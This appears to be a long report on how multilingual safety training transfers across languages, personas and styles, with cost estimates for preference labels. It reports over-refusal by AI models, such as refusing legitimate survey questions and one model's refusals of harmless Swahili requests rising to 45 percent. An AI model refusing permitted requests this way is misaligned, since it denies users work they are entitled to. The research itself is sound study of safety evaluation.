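Early evidence suggested that training a model to avoid toxic text in English also reduces toxicity in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train several models on 24,576 English preference pairs, each containing a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then tested the models in 17 languages, sampling 25 short continuations of each prompt. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent.

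Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters started at 49 to 64 percent and ended at 14 to 23 percent. Their training used adapters that changed less than 2 percent of the weights, which probably explains the smaller improvement.

To find out why English labels worked in other languages, Li and colleagues looked at mGPT's neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the text by making certain words more likely. Using a classifier trained on English comments, they found that 36 of the 196,608 neurons were active on toxic prompts and promoted toxic words. Some of these neurons promoted related words in several languages at once. Turning all 36 down, without retraining, lowered average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO had also made these neurons less active in every language, so the English labels had changed a part of the network that all the languages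 use.

The improvement still varied between languages. A test called bilingual sentence retrieval predicted much of this variation. It has three steps:

1. Take a set of sentences (here 200) in English and in another language.
2. For each sentence in the other language, find the English sentence with the most similar internal vector.
3. Count how often that sentence is the correct translation.

The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the reduction in toxicity was 0.73, so retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in that reduction. Spanish, Italian and Dutch were among the languages with high accuracy and large reductions. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and mGPT's pretraining data included less text in these four languages than in the others. A team can measure retrieval accuracy on its own model with translated sentences and no safety labels.

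### Refusing harmful requests

Li and colleagues noted that training to refuse harmful requests had transferred less well in earlier studies. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* with RefusEU, a set of preference pairs in 12 European languages. Each pair has a harmful request, a preferred refusal and a rejected unsafe answer. They started from two versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably, so that any refusals after training would mostly come from the new data.

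The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of text online, are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
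|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English removed most of the unsafe answers in every language. But in the larger model it left 9.1 percent in the low-resource languages, compared with 0.8 percent after training on all twelve languages. Slovenian was the worst, at 19.8 percent. The twelve-language set also had twelve times as many pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of more languages from that of more data.

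In the low-resource group, training the smaller model on English seems to work better than training it on all twelve languages. But the English-trained model often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal of a German request counts as safe in this test, but a conditional language model asked for German has failed by answering in English. A team should therefore report how often responses are both safe and in the requested language.

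The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. Unsafe answers in the other eleven languages averaged 2.7 percent after training on English and 22 percent after training on Latvian. Training transferred well between Spanish and Portuguese, with unsafe rates of about 2 percent in both directions. Labels seem to improve safety in other languages more when they are in a language the model knows well.

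*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that languages in which a model refuses reliably largely share an internal refusal signal, but Bashkir and Tajik have only a weak one.

### MSafeTemp: one template, many languages

The largest test of transfer between languages is MSafeTemp, a data set from October 2026. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built it from templates in *How I Aligned Your Model*. A language model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks, translates the surrounding text, and fills the blanks in the new language.

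Each template produces one request with a harmful entry, one with an entry specific to the local culture, and one with a harmless entry. For example, a question about buying a substance could concern a banned drug or a cough medicine. The harmful and harmless versions have nearly the same wording, so a model has to learn to refuse based on the content rather than the type of sentence. CoSAlign creates a similar contrast by showing the same prompt under permissive and restrictive rules.

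Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages for training, but kept 500 of the original requests, with all their variants, for testing. They expanded another 200 requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, used only for testing. Splitting the data by original request keeps translations of test requests out of the training data.

Fluent speakers with safety expertise made 600 judgements in 11 languages. They rated the prompts as natural (4.43 out of 5) and culturally fitting (4.46). They agreed with 91 percent of the harmful labels but only 65 percent of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. Some refusals scored as mistakes may therefore be reasonable.

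#### English results that mislead in both directions

The researchers first tested existing open models. The table uses the 200 test-only requests and their variants.

| Model | Unsafe answers, English originals | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
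| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

Llama was least safe in English. Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the 200 English originals but failed on more than one in eight translated requests. Its true failure rate in English is probably below 1.5 percent, so chance can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from the new entries in the templates, since the translated rate averages many variants while the English rate covers only the originals.

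Most models gave fewer unsafe answers to requests with local entries, but these requests exposed different failures. When only the entry changed, 40 to 45 percent of the requests that failed in at least one version failed in both. A team that translates its English safety test will miss many failures that local examples would reveal.

#### Languages left out of training

Neuwinger and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on a mix of the templates and general instruction data, followed by DPO. Their final test used prompts in 43 non-English languages from the training data and 16 languages absent from it, such as Welsh, Urdu and Zulu.

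| Unsafe answers | Trained languages | Untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1% | 11.0 → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8% | 15.1 → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0% | 16.0 → 2.1% |

Unsafe answers fell by about 88 percent in the languages with safety training data and by 78 to 87 percent in those without it. Many of the languages without safety data are closely related to ones that had it, as Bosnian is to Croatian and Galician is to Portuguese. The experiment used 44 training languages and doesn't show how few would have been enough.

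Some languages had worse results than the average. For Apertus, unsafe answers in Zulu fell only from 12.4 to 9.7 percent. For Olmo, unsafe answers in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent even though Amharic was one of the training languages, so having labels in a language does not guarantee safe answers in it. One possible reason for the rise is that Olmo could barely answer in Amharic before, and training made it more fluent without teaching it which requests to refuse.

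#### What the training cost

The same training changed how often the models refused harmless requests and how well they solved mathematics problems. In this table, the first two columns show averages over the non-English languages, and the last shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
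| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4% | 10.3 → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9% | 2.7 → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0% | 4.5 → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made all three models refuse harmless requests more often, with rates reaching 28.4 percent for Olmo and 14.1 percent for Llama. DPO then lowered the rates, but Olmo's remained too high. In English, Olmo's rate hardly changed (10.3 percent before training and 10.1 percent after), while in Swahili it rose from 0.3 to 45.1 percent, so testing only in English would have missed the increase.

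The researchers suspect that the general instruction data, rather than the safety data, caused much of the loss in mathematics. Their other experiments support this, since GSM8K scores changed by less than one point in four of five model families when they fine-tuned pretrained models on the safety data alone. A team can reduce the risk of such a loss by mixing the safety examples with instruction data it already trusts.

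### Why the three behaviours transfer differently

Toxicity is a property of the words in a response. Making threats and insults less likely is right for almost any prompt, so a model can become less toxic without understanding much of the request. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that turning down a few shared neurons reduced toxicity in 17 languages.

A model has to recognize that a request is harmful before it can refuse it, so refusal depends on how well the model understands the language. Answering harmless requests is even harder, because the model has to distinguish them from harmful ones that look similar.

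A simple model from signal detection shows how the last two behaviours are linked. Suppose a language model gives each request an internal harm score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Scores average 0 for harmless requests and d for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| | d | Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
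| Well-known language | 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Poorly known language | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Poorly known language, lower threshold | 2 | 0 | 2% | 50% |

The last row looks safe on a test of harmful requests, but the model has merely become more cautious about everything. To tell the two kinds of improvement apart, a team can estimate d from both rates:

d = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

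Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 98 percent becomes about 2. If every response that isn't unsafe counts as a refusal, the averages for Llama give d = 2.7 before the MSafeTemp training and 3.7 after it. For Apertus, d rose from 2.5 to 3.7, while for Olmo it stayed at 2.7. Llama and Apertus became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but Olmo mainly became more cautious. These estimates are rough because they combine many languages and some of the harmless labels are doubtful.

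Every preferred response in the RefusEU data set is a refusal, and the safety test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A team should therefore include matched harmless requests in both its training data and its tests, in every language it can.

### Weak language skills or a gap for particular requests

An unsafe answer in Swahili may have several causes. The model may be unsafe in general, the request may be hard to judge in any language, or the model may be weaker in Swahili. A fourth possibility is that the model misjudges that particular request in Swahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with item response theory, a method that educational testers use to distinguish a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. A simplified version of their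 formula is

P(safe) = σ( a · [ model's safety in the language − (request's hardness + language's difficulty + specific gap) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the parameter *a* measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. The specific gap is an interaction between request and language, meaning the extra difficulty of one request in one language after the formula has accounted for everything else.

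Suppose a = 1, the model's safety is 3 and the request's hardness is 1. In English, the language difficulty and the specific gap are both zero, so the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88 percent. A language difficulty of 0.3 lowers it to 85 percent, and adding a specific gap of 1 lowers it to 67 percent. In that case, additional general training in the language would help little, but labels for similar requests in that language could help a lot.

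The researchers applied the method to 1.9 million responses from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, using 315 requests in each of ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings. Specific gaps made requests harder than expected most often in Javanese (44 percent of requests) and Swahili (34 percent), compared with 17 to 27 percent in the other languages. The largest gaps often involved physical harms such as theft and weapons.

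Poor translation explained only about 1 percent of the variation in these gaps, although six severe mistranslations were among the extreme cases. Native speakers also examined 30 well-translated requests with very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that seemed less threatening in the other language.

As in the MSafeTemp results, English was not always the safest language. It was the least safe for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok. For Grok, 22.0 percent of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Failure to understand the Bengali requests does not appear to explain this gap, since only 2.2 percent of Grok's responses showed signs of incomprehension, and correcting for it changed the rates by less than one point.

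The method can also help a team choose what to check in a language that has no test results. When the researchers left out a whole language, the formula still rated a random safe response as more likely to be safe than a random unsafe one 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A team could use results from its tested languages to predict which requests are most likely to fail in a new one, and have people review those first. It should sample several responses to each request, because the models' safety decisions varied more between attempts in low-resource languages.

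### How personas interact with language

A persona can also change what a model refuses, and the size of the change can depend on the language. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, 2026) asked 26 models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts told the model to imagine being a citizen of the country (the persona framing), and others told it to predict how an average citizen would answer (the observer framing). The table shows refusals of 29 questions on sensitive topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance.

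| | English | Native language |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 24.1% | 16.2% |
| Observer | 17.6% | 16.4% |

Changing to the native language lowered refusals by 7.9 points in the persona framing and by 1.2 points in the observer framing, an interaction of 6.7 points. Zahraei and colleagues say observer refusals rose in the native language, but the average fell slightly, so the direction in that framing is unclear. Either way, the effect of language depends on the framing.

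These are legitimate survey questions, so refusing to answer them is overcautious. The results don't show whether refusals of harmful requests would also fall when a persona speaks its native language.

Preference training seems to have added much of this caution. In the English persona framing, one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model refused 9.3 percent of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6 percent after DPO, and 35.7 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give were no less accurate after the later stages.

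The prompt language can also reduce differences between personas. The models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5 percent of questions when asked in English and 66.5 percent when asked in Arabic. A team that tests its personas only in English could overestimate how distinct they are in Arabic.

#### The assistant's own persona

Without instructions to act otherwise, a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared how Qwen3-32B represents this persona in 31 languages. For each language, they averaged the model's internal vectors when it answered as itself, then subtracted the average from when it played other roles, which gave a direction that points towards the assistant persona.

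They compared the directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Similarity to English averaged 0.743 over the 30 other languages, and was 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate measurements in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so measurement noise explains only a small part of the difference. Similarity to English was generally higher for languages with more text online, but Chinese had only 0.621 despite its large share of web pages.

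Zhao and colleagues found that a trained behaviour spreads less between system prompts that a model represents differently. If languages work the same way, safety training for the English assistant should spread to Spanish more easily than to Swahili. Yoo and colleagues did not train models to test this.

Their data do show a more basic problem: the model fully played the role it was given in 82 percent of responses in high-resource languages but only 38 percent in low-resource ones. If the model answers poorly as a Swahili-speaking surveyor, it may not have adopted the surveyor persona at all. A team should check that the model adopts the persona in that language before testing how the persona combines with a safety level.

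#### Professional settings and unusual traits

Setting a prompt in a professional context can make a model refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested requests from a benchmark for excessive refusals, with and without a supreme-court context. For Llama 3.1 8B, the context raised the average refusal rate over five topics from 17 to 46 percent in French and from 16 to 52 percent in German. For Apertus, its effect was much weaker in German than in French. In the running example, a team should therefore check that the professional safety level produces more informative answers in every language.

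Personas with an opinion that is unlikely given the rest of their description also need separate tests because, as described earlier, models follow them less reliably. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) calls such opinions incongruous and gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because of concerns about the power grid.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined pairs of personality traits in two open models. Two traits that a model already showed by default reinforced each other. When only one was a default trait, either the two reinforced each other or one dominated, usually the default. Both traits weakened only when neither was a default. A team that gives a persona two unusual traits can't assume the combination is safe, even if each trait was safe alone.

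### How style training can weaken safety

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model less safe, especially when it answers requests in the same style as those examples. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples in a single style, such as lists or poems. They then tested it on harmful requests in several styles. Unsafe answers increased in every style, and they increased most in the style used for training. Training on varied styles caused the smallest overall increase.

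The researchers suggest that a model trained on many harmless examples in one style learns to associate that style with harmless requests. This resembles the shortcut described earlier, in which a model associates a persona with its usual format. The increase was much smaller when the researchers mixed in examples without the style.

They then tried adding safety examples. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles: lists, poems, news, legal documents, Shakespearean English and code. The table shows the average percentage-point change in unsafe answers when the harmful requests used the same style as the training data.

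| Model | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | 50 safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +28.6 | +11.6 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +34.6 | +3.2 | −10.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +16.7 | +4.9 | −6.1 |

With 50 safety examples in the matching style, all three models were safer than before fine-tuning. Shakespearean English accounts for more than half of the average improvement for Qwen and Llama, because these models had often been unsafe in that style. But the rate of unsafe responses also fell in each of the other five styles. The safety examples had little effect on the quality of the models' responses to ordinary requests in the trained style.

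Safety labels transferred only partly between styles, as they did between languages. With safety examples in mixed styles, Llama's unsafe answers to list requests fell by 3 points, but its unsafe answers to poem requests still rose by 17 points.

In the running example, adding a large set of harmless casual responses could weaken refusals of casual requests, even if the team left its safety data unchanged. Fifty safety examples for each of the five styles would total 250. Xiao and colleagues did not vary the language, so it is unclear whether casual English safety examples would also preserve refusals of casual German requests.

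The earlier plan to label all 600 triples of language, persona and safety level would add some of this variety, as long as each safety level appears in every style. Apart from CoSAlign, whose rules vary with the condition, the studies in this section classed each request as either acceptable or harmful for everyone. The three safety levels require more than that, because the right answer to a question like the earlier one about mould depends on whether the user is a child or a professional. To test whether the model makes that distinction in German, the team needs to ask the same question at both levels and have a German speaker check that the professional's answer is complete and the child's is safe.

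## Weighing the cost of more labels

A German speaker has to spend time checking whether a German-speaking surveyor's answer suits a child. Published annotation costs range from 8 cents to more than $30 per item, so labeling the same list of combinations can be cheap or unaffordable depending on who has to judge the responses.

### What a label costs

Several dataset papers from 2025 and 2026 report what their teams paid. At the cheaper end, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used the crowdsourcing site Prolific to label short TikTok comments, and *CrossNews-UA* (2025) paid crowd workers in line with Ukraine's minimum wage to compare news articles. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) bought questions and answers from native speakers. *LexPilot* (2026) hired Chinese undergraduates at $7 an hour to write requests for legal advice.

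Other projects needed experts. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal specialists to revise and rate questions and answers, and *ProMedical* (2026) asked licensed physicians to compare two responses and check them against detailed criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers compare pieces of legal work. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated the price of ordinary preference pairs from an older project that spent at least $60,000 on about 45,000 examples.

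| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Label for a short comment | $0.08 |
| Comparison of two news articles | $0.26 |
| Question and answer from a native speaker | $0.50–0.70 |
| Request for legal advice written by a student | $0.70 |
| Korean legal question revised or rated by a specialist | $0.94 |
| Ordinary preference pair (estimate) | $1.30 |
| Medical preference pair judged by a physician | $4 |
| Comparison of legal work by a lawyer | $4 or $32 |

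The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison. That time is worth $4 at the $125 an hour that Yang and colleagues assumed for lawyers recruited through a data company, and $32 at the $1,000 an hour they assumed for lawyers at large firms, who worked for free.

Labeling costs depend as much on pay rates as on the time the work takes. Physicians in the *ProMedical* project spent about 30 minutes on each pair, so $4 a pair amounts to about $8 an hour. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. At the American rate, a 30-minute pair would cost $100.

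Time per item also varies. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a simple judgement took just under a minute, and a written explanation added about five minutes. Comparing two long responses took seven minutes in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025).

Labeling text in languages with little online presence doesn't necessarily cost more per hour. *GENDIS* (2026) reports daily rates of about $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10 to $14 in Kenya. For many languages, finding suitable annotators is a bigger problem than paying them.

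### Pricing the 18,000 combinations

Suppose the team wants 100 comparisons for each combination it labels. The table shows what the designs described earlier would cost at 1 cent per generated pair, $1.30 per comparison by an ordinary annotator and $4 per comparison by an expert.

| Design | Combinations | Comparisons | Generated | Ordinary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 40 | 4,000 | $40 | $5,200 | $16,000 |
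| All pairs | 200 | 20,000 | $200 | $26,000 | $80,000 |
| The team's 900 | 900 | 90,000 | $900 | $117,000 | $360,000 |
| All triples | at least 1,200 | 120,000 | $1,200 | $156,000 | $480,000 |
| Complete | 18,000 | 1,800,000 | $18,000 | $2,340,000 | $7,200,000 |

At 57 seconds per comparison, labeling the list that covers all pairs takes about 320 hours. Labeling the complete grid takes 28,500 hours, or about 16 years for one full-time annotator.

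The actual cost is likely to be higher. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 over six weeks as small, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. Suppliers tend to favour large customers, and buyers need to book work in fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Preference data also work best when the responses come from a recent version of the model in training, so a team can't expect comparisons bought now to be as useful two models later.

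#### Spreading a fixed budget

With money for 20,000 comparisons, the team can buy 500 for each of 40 combinations, 100 for each of 200, or about 17 for each of 1,200. If it covered the complete grid, it could buy only about one per combination. By the formula given earlier, the standard error of an interaction measured from four particular combinations is 0.2 standard deviations with 100 comparisons per combination and about 0.5 with 17.

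Spreading the labels over more combinations reduces precision less if the team mainly cares about pairs of a language and a persona. Each pair gets 100 comparisons in both the 200-combination and the 1,200-combination design, but the larger design spreads them over six formats. The team therefore loses precision about single combinations but not about the pair as a whole.

*Radiomap Blind Prediction under Incomplete Observation* (2026), a study of models that predict radio signal strength, found that covering both the relevant places and the relevant equipment settings in the training data helped more than adding samples of each. Covering more conditions first seems sensible for text too, though radio maps are a distant comparison.

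However, a very small data set can make a model worse. When Banerjee and colleagues trained one model to summarize using 230 human-labelled pairs, the share of its summaries that a judge preferred to reference summaries fell from 41 to 20 percent. They needed about 6,000 pairs to bring it back to the starting level. But 50 safety examples per style were enough in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues described earlier. The amount a team needs depends on what the model already does well, so a small training run is a better guide than a fixed number.

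### Generated labels and human checks

The generated pairs in Banerjee and colleagues' study cost 1.0 cent each for general requests and 1.9 cents for summaries. Nearly all the money went to the judge, which voted 32 times on each pair. For the general requests, writing the conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67. A generator ten times as expensive would have raised the cost per pair only from 1.02 to about 1.15 cents, so there is little reason to economize on the generator.

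Human checks cost far more than generation. Generating 100 pairs for each of 200 combinations costs about $200. If people then check 50 responses per combination, as suggested earlier, the 10,000 checks cost $13,000 at $1.30 each. The difference can be even larger for expert work. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a list of grading criteria cost $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and 2 cents when a model did.

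Generated data can also be better value for training. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human and generated pairs to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the improvement from generated pairs came within the first few hundred dollars. Between $100 and $1,000 bought only 76 to 769 human pairs, and even the best human data for general requests barely changed the models. With 10,000 human pairs, which cost $13,000, two of the three models beat their best generated-data results on general requests, but none did on summaries. A language model graded all the results, which may have favoured generated data.

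Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than using the better one alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined them more effectively by using human labels to guide language-model judges and to train a reward model that filtered millions of other pairs. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the resulting data averaged 83.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with about 74 when no human labels guided the process. Human-verified pairs made up only a few percent of the final data. A team with a small budget for human labels may therefore gain more by using them to correct its judge than by mixing them into a large generated set.

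Lambert writes that generated text has largely replaced human writing in instruction data, while leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Models may also write some languages too badly to generate usable data. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) generated labels for 30 languages at about $77 per language, but gave up on others, including Amharic and Hausa, because the models wrote them badly. Newer models probably write them better, but a team should have a speaker of the language read a sample before relying on the generated text.

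### Finding people who qualify for several attributes

Someone labeling a comparison for a Slovenian surveyor speaking to a child needs to know Slovenian, building work and what is safe to tell children. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, a large pool by research standards. Suppose that 1 in 50 people in such a pool spoke Slovenian and 1 in 100 knew building work. If the two skills were unrelated, 1 in 5,000 people would have both, and there would be about an even chance that nobody in the pool did.

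Annotators with even one required skill can be hard to find. *CulturALL* (2026) relied on 15 volunteers for 14 languages. Four were not native speakers, including the only annotators for English and Spanish.

The team can divide the work instead. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, a 2025 paper on judging summaries, a model translated Chinese summaries into English, native speakers checked the translations, and other annotators then judged the English. A building expert could likewise judge the surveyor's advice from a checked English translation. But English doesn't distinguish a formal "you" from a familiar one, so a Slovenian speaker still has to judge the style, and neither of them alone can tell whether the whole response works.

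When annotators are scarce, they can also provide more information per response. In the 2025 study of long responses, annotators were only 9 percent slower when they marked the passages they liked and disliked. The researchers used these marks to build extra preference pairs, so each comparison produced about ten pairs instead of one.

For high-risk labels, two annotators can judge each pair and a senior colleague can settle disagreements, as in the *ProMedical* project. If the two agree 80 percent of the time, this takes an average of 2.2 judgements per pair. A majority vote among three people gives the same result but takes three judgements per pair.

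The list that covers all pairs needs 1,000 comparisons per language. One person could make them in about 16 hours, but the model would then learn that person's idea of casual German. People in the five-country project made a median of 67 comparisons each, and at that rate the work would take 15 people per language.

### Choosing the next combinations after a test

Active learning means using the results so far to decide what to label next. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, developed a version based on set-difference coverage. For each unlabelled item, they count the groups of values that appear nowhere in the labelled data, and give larger groups less weight:

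score = m₁ + m₂/2 + m₃/3 + …

Here m₂ is the number of missing pairs, m₃ the number of missing triples, and so on. Suppose casual German is the only pair missing from the labels. A five-attribute combination that contains it also has three missing triples, three missing groups of four and one missing group of five. Its score is 1/2 + 3/3 + 3/4 + 1/5 = 2.45. If only one triple is missing, the score is 1/3 + 2/4 + 1/5, or about 1.03.

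Katragadda and colleagues tested the method on six public data sets with 414 to 28,066 examples, such as board positions and descriptions of cars. A classifier started with about 2 percent of the labels and received 25 or 100 more in each round. Choosing examples by coverage alone did worse than choosing at random on four of the six data sets. Multiplying the coverage score by the classifier's uncertainty beat random selection on five of the six, though only by 0.2 to 6.5 percent. The examples chosen this way were also the best overall for training other kinds of classifier, which would be useful to a team that expects to replace its model.

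For a language model, the team could multiply the coverage score by the failure rate in its tests. If combinations with casual German fail 4 percent of the time, their priority is 2.45 × 0.04 = 0.10. A combination with one new triple and a failure rate of 30 percent gets 1.03 × 0.30 = 0.31, so the team would label it first. The team should recalculate the scores after each choice, because otherwise it may fill a whole batch with combinations that contain the same missing pair.

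Missing combinations should also be labeled alongside familiar ones. Cody and colleagues further trained a classifier of upright digits on rotated ones. Using only images with a missing pair did not improve accuracy, and adding such images to a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Results improved when they sampled from whole regions that contained images with missing pairs. By analogy, a team that finds casual German missing should label it with several personas and formats, along with more examples of formal German and casual English.

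#### Does coverage predict error?

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, compared examples that classifiers got right with those they got wrong, across six data sets and three types of classifier. Coverage relative to the training data differed between the two groups in almost every case. The size of the difference depended mainly on the data set.

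Some of this difference may be an artefact of group size. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training interactions that were missing from each group, and more will be missing from a small group whatever it contains. Accurate classifiers make few mistakes, so their group of errors is small. The difference did grow with accuracy, as we would expect if group size contributed to it.

The researchers also transformed the data to move examples from different classes further apart. This increased the difference in 10 of 18 tests and reduced it in three. But the transformation used the correct class of every example, including those in the test set, and a team still choosing what to label doesn't have that information.

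Other evidence is less favourable to coverage. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used SCAN, a test in which models turn simple commands into sequences of actions. It found that how often concepts appeared in training, alone or together, was only weakly related to whether a model got an example right. Models trained on the same examples from different random starting points also made different errors, so no measure of the data alone could have predicted them all.

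Even an accurate prediction of errors may be a poor guide to labelling. *A budget-dependent crossover between coverage- and response-based training-set selection* (2026) reports that, in models that simulate atoms, error was closely related to how unfamiliar an example was. But on one data set, training on the examples with the largest errors led to an average error of 314, compared with 227 for random selection and 221 for selection by coverage. The hardest examples may be too unusual to teach a model much about the rest.

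These studies concern classifiers, small sequence models and physical simulations, and none tested labels for a conditional language model. Measuring coverage is an easy way to find combinations worth testing. The test results should then count for more than the coverage score, and part of each new batch should be chosen at random for comparison.

### When another label is worth its price

To compare combinations, the team can estimate what their labels would be worth:

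expected benefit = N · Δ · H

N is the number of requests the model will receive for the combination, Δ is the expected fall in the model's failure rate on those requests, and H is the average harm per failure, measured in money. The labels are worth buying if the benefit exceeds their price. The figures below are invented.

| | Casual English from a tutor | Slovenian surveyor speaking to a child |
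|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected change in failure rate | 4 → 3.5% | 10 → 4% |
| Harm per failure | $0.02 | $50 |
| Expected benefit | $100 | $6,000 |
| Labels | 100 at $1.30 | 350 at $4 |
| Price | $130 | $1,400 |

The surveyor labels are a better purchase than the tutor labels, even though users request the tutor 500 times as often. Harm is difficult to price, but a rough estimate can be enough. The surveyor labels are worth buying if an average failure does at least $12 of harm, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is $30 or $80.

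Labels for one combination often affect how the model handles others, and the estimate should include those effects. If the tutor's half-point improvement carried over to ten million other casual requests, the benefit would be $1,100. If the labels also made the model refuse harmless requests, the team should subtract the cost of those refusals.

One objection is that the rule neglects people who speak small languages. They make fewer requests, and annotators for their languages are harder to find, so their combinations tend to come last. A team that doesn't want this result can set a minimum standard for every language and apply the rule only to the money left over.

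#### Whether to label or test first

The expected fall in the failure rate is usually the least certain part of the estimate. Suppose the surveyor fails either 10 percent of the time, which labels would reduce to 4 percent, or 1 percent of the time, which labels would not change. An expert can check 50 responses for $200, and the team buys the labels if at least two fail. Under this rule, the team would skip useful labels 3 percent of the time if the failure rate is 10 percent, and buy useless ones 9 percent of the time if it is 1 percent. The table shows the expected benefit after costs.

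| Chance that labels would help | Label at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$800 | $130 |
| 30% | $400 | $1,050 |
| 90% | $4,000 | $3,790 |

Testing first is better when the team is unsure whether more labels will help, because it often avoids spending $1,400 on labels that don't help. When the team is confident in the labels, the test mostly adds cost.

A test can measure how much room a model has to improve, but not whether more labels will improve it. In the MSafeTemp experiments, one model gave more unsafe answers in Amharic after training that included Amharic. If the team doubts that more labels will help, it can buy a small batch, retrain and test again before paying for the rest.

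Finding no failures in 50 responses is also too little evidence when failures would be very harmful. To show that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, the team needs about 300 responses without a failure, which cost $1,200. Testing a rare, dangerous combination convincingly can therefore cost nearly as much as labeling it.

### When to stop, and when to restrict the product

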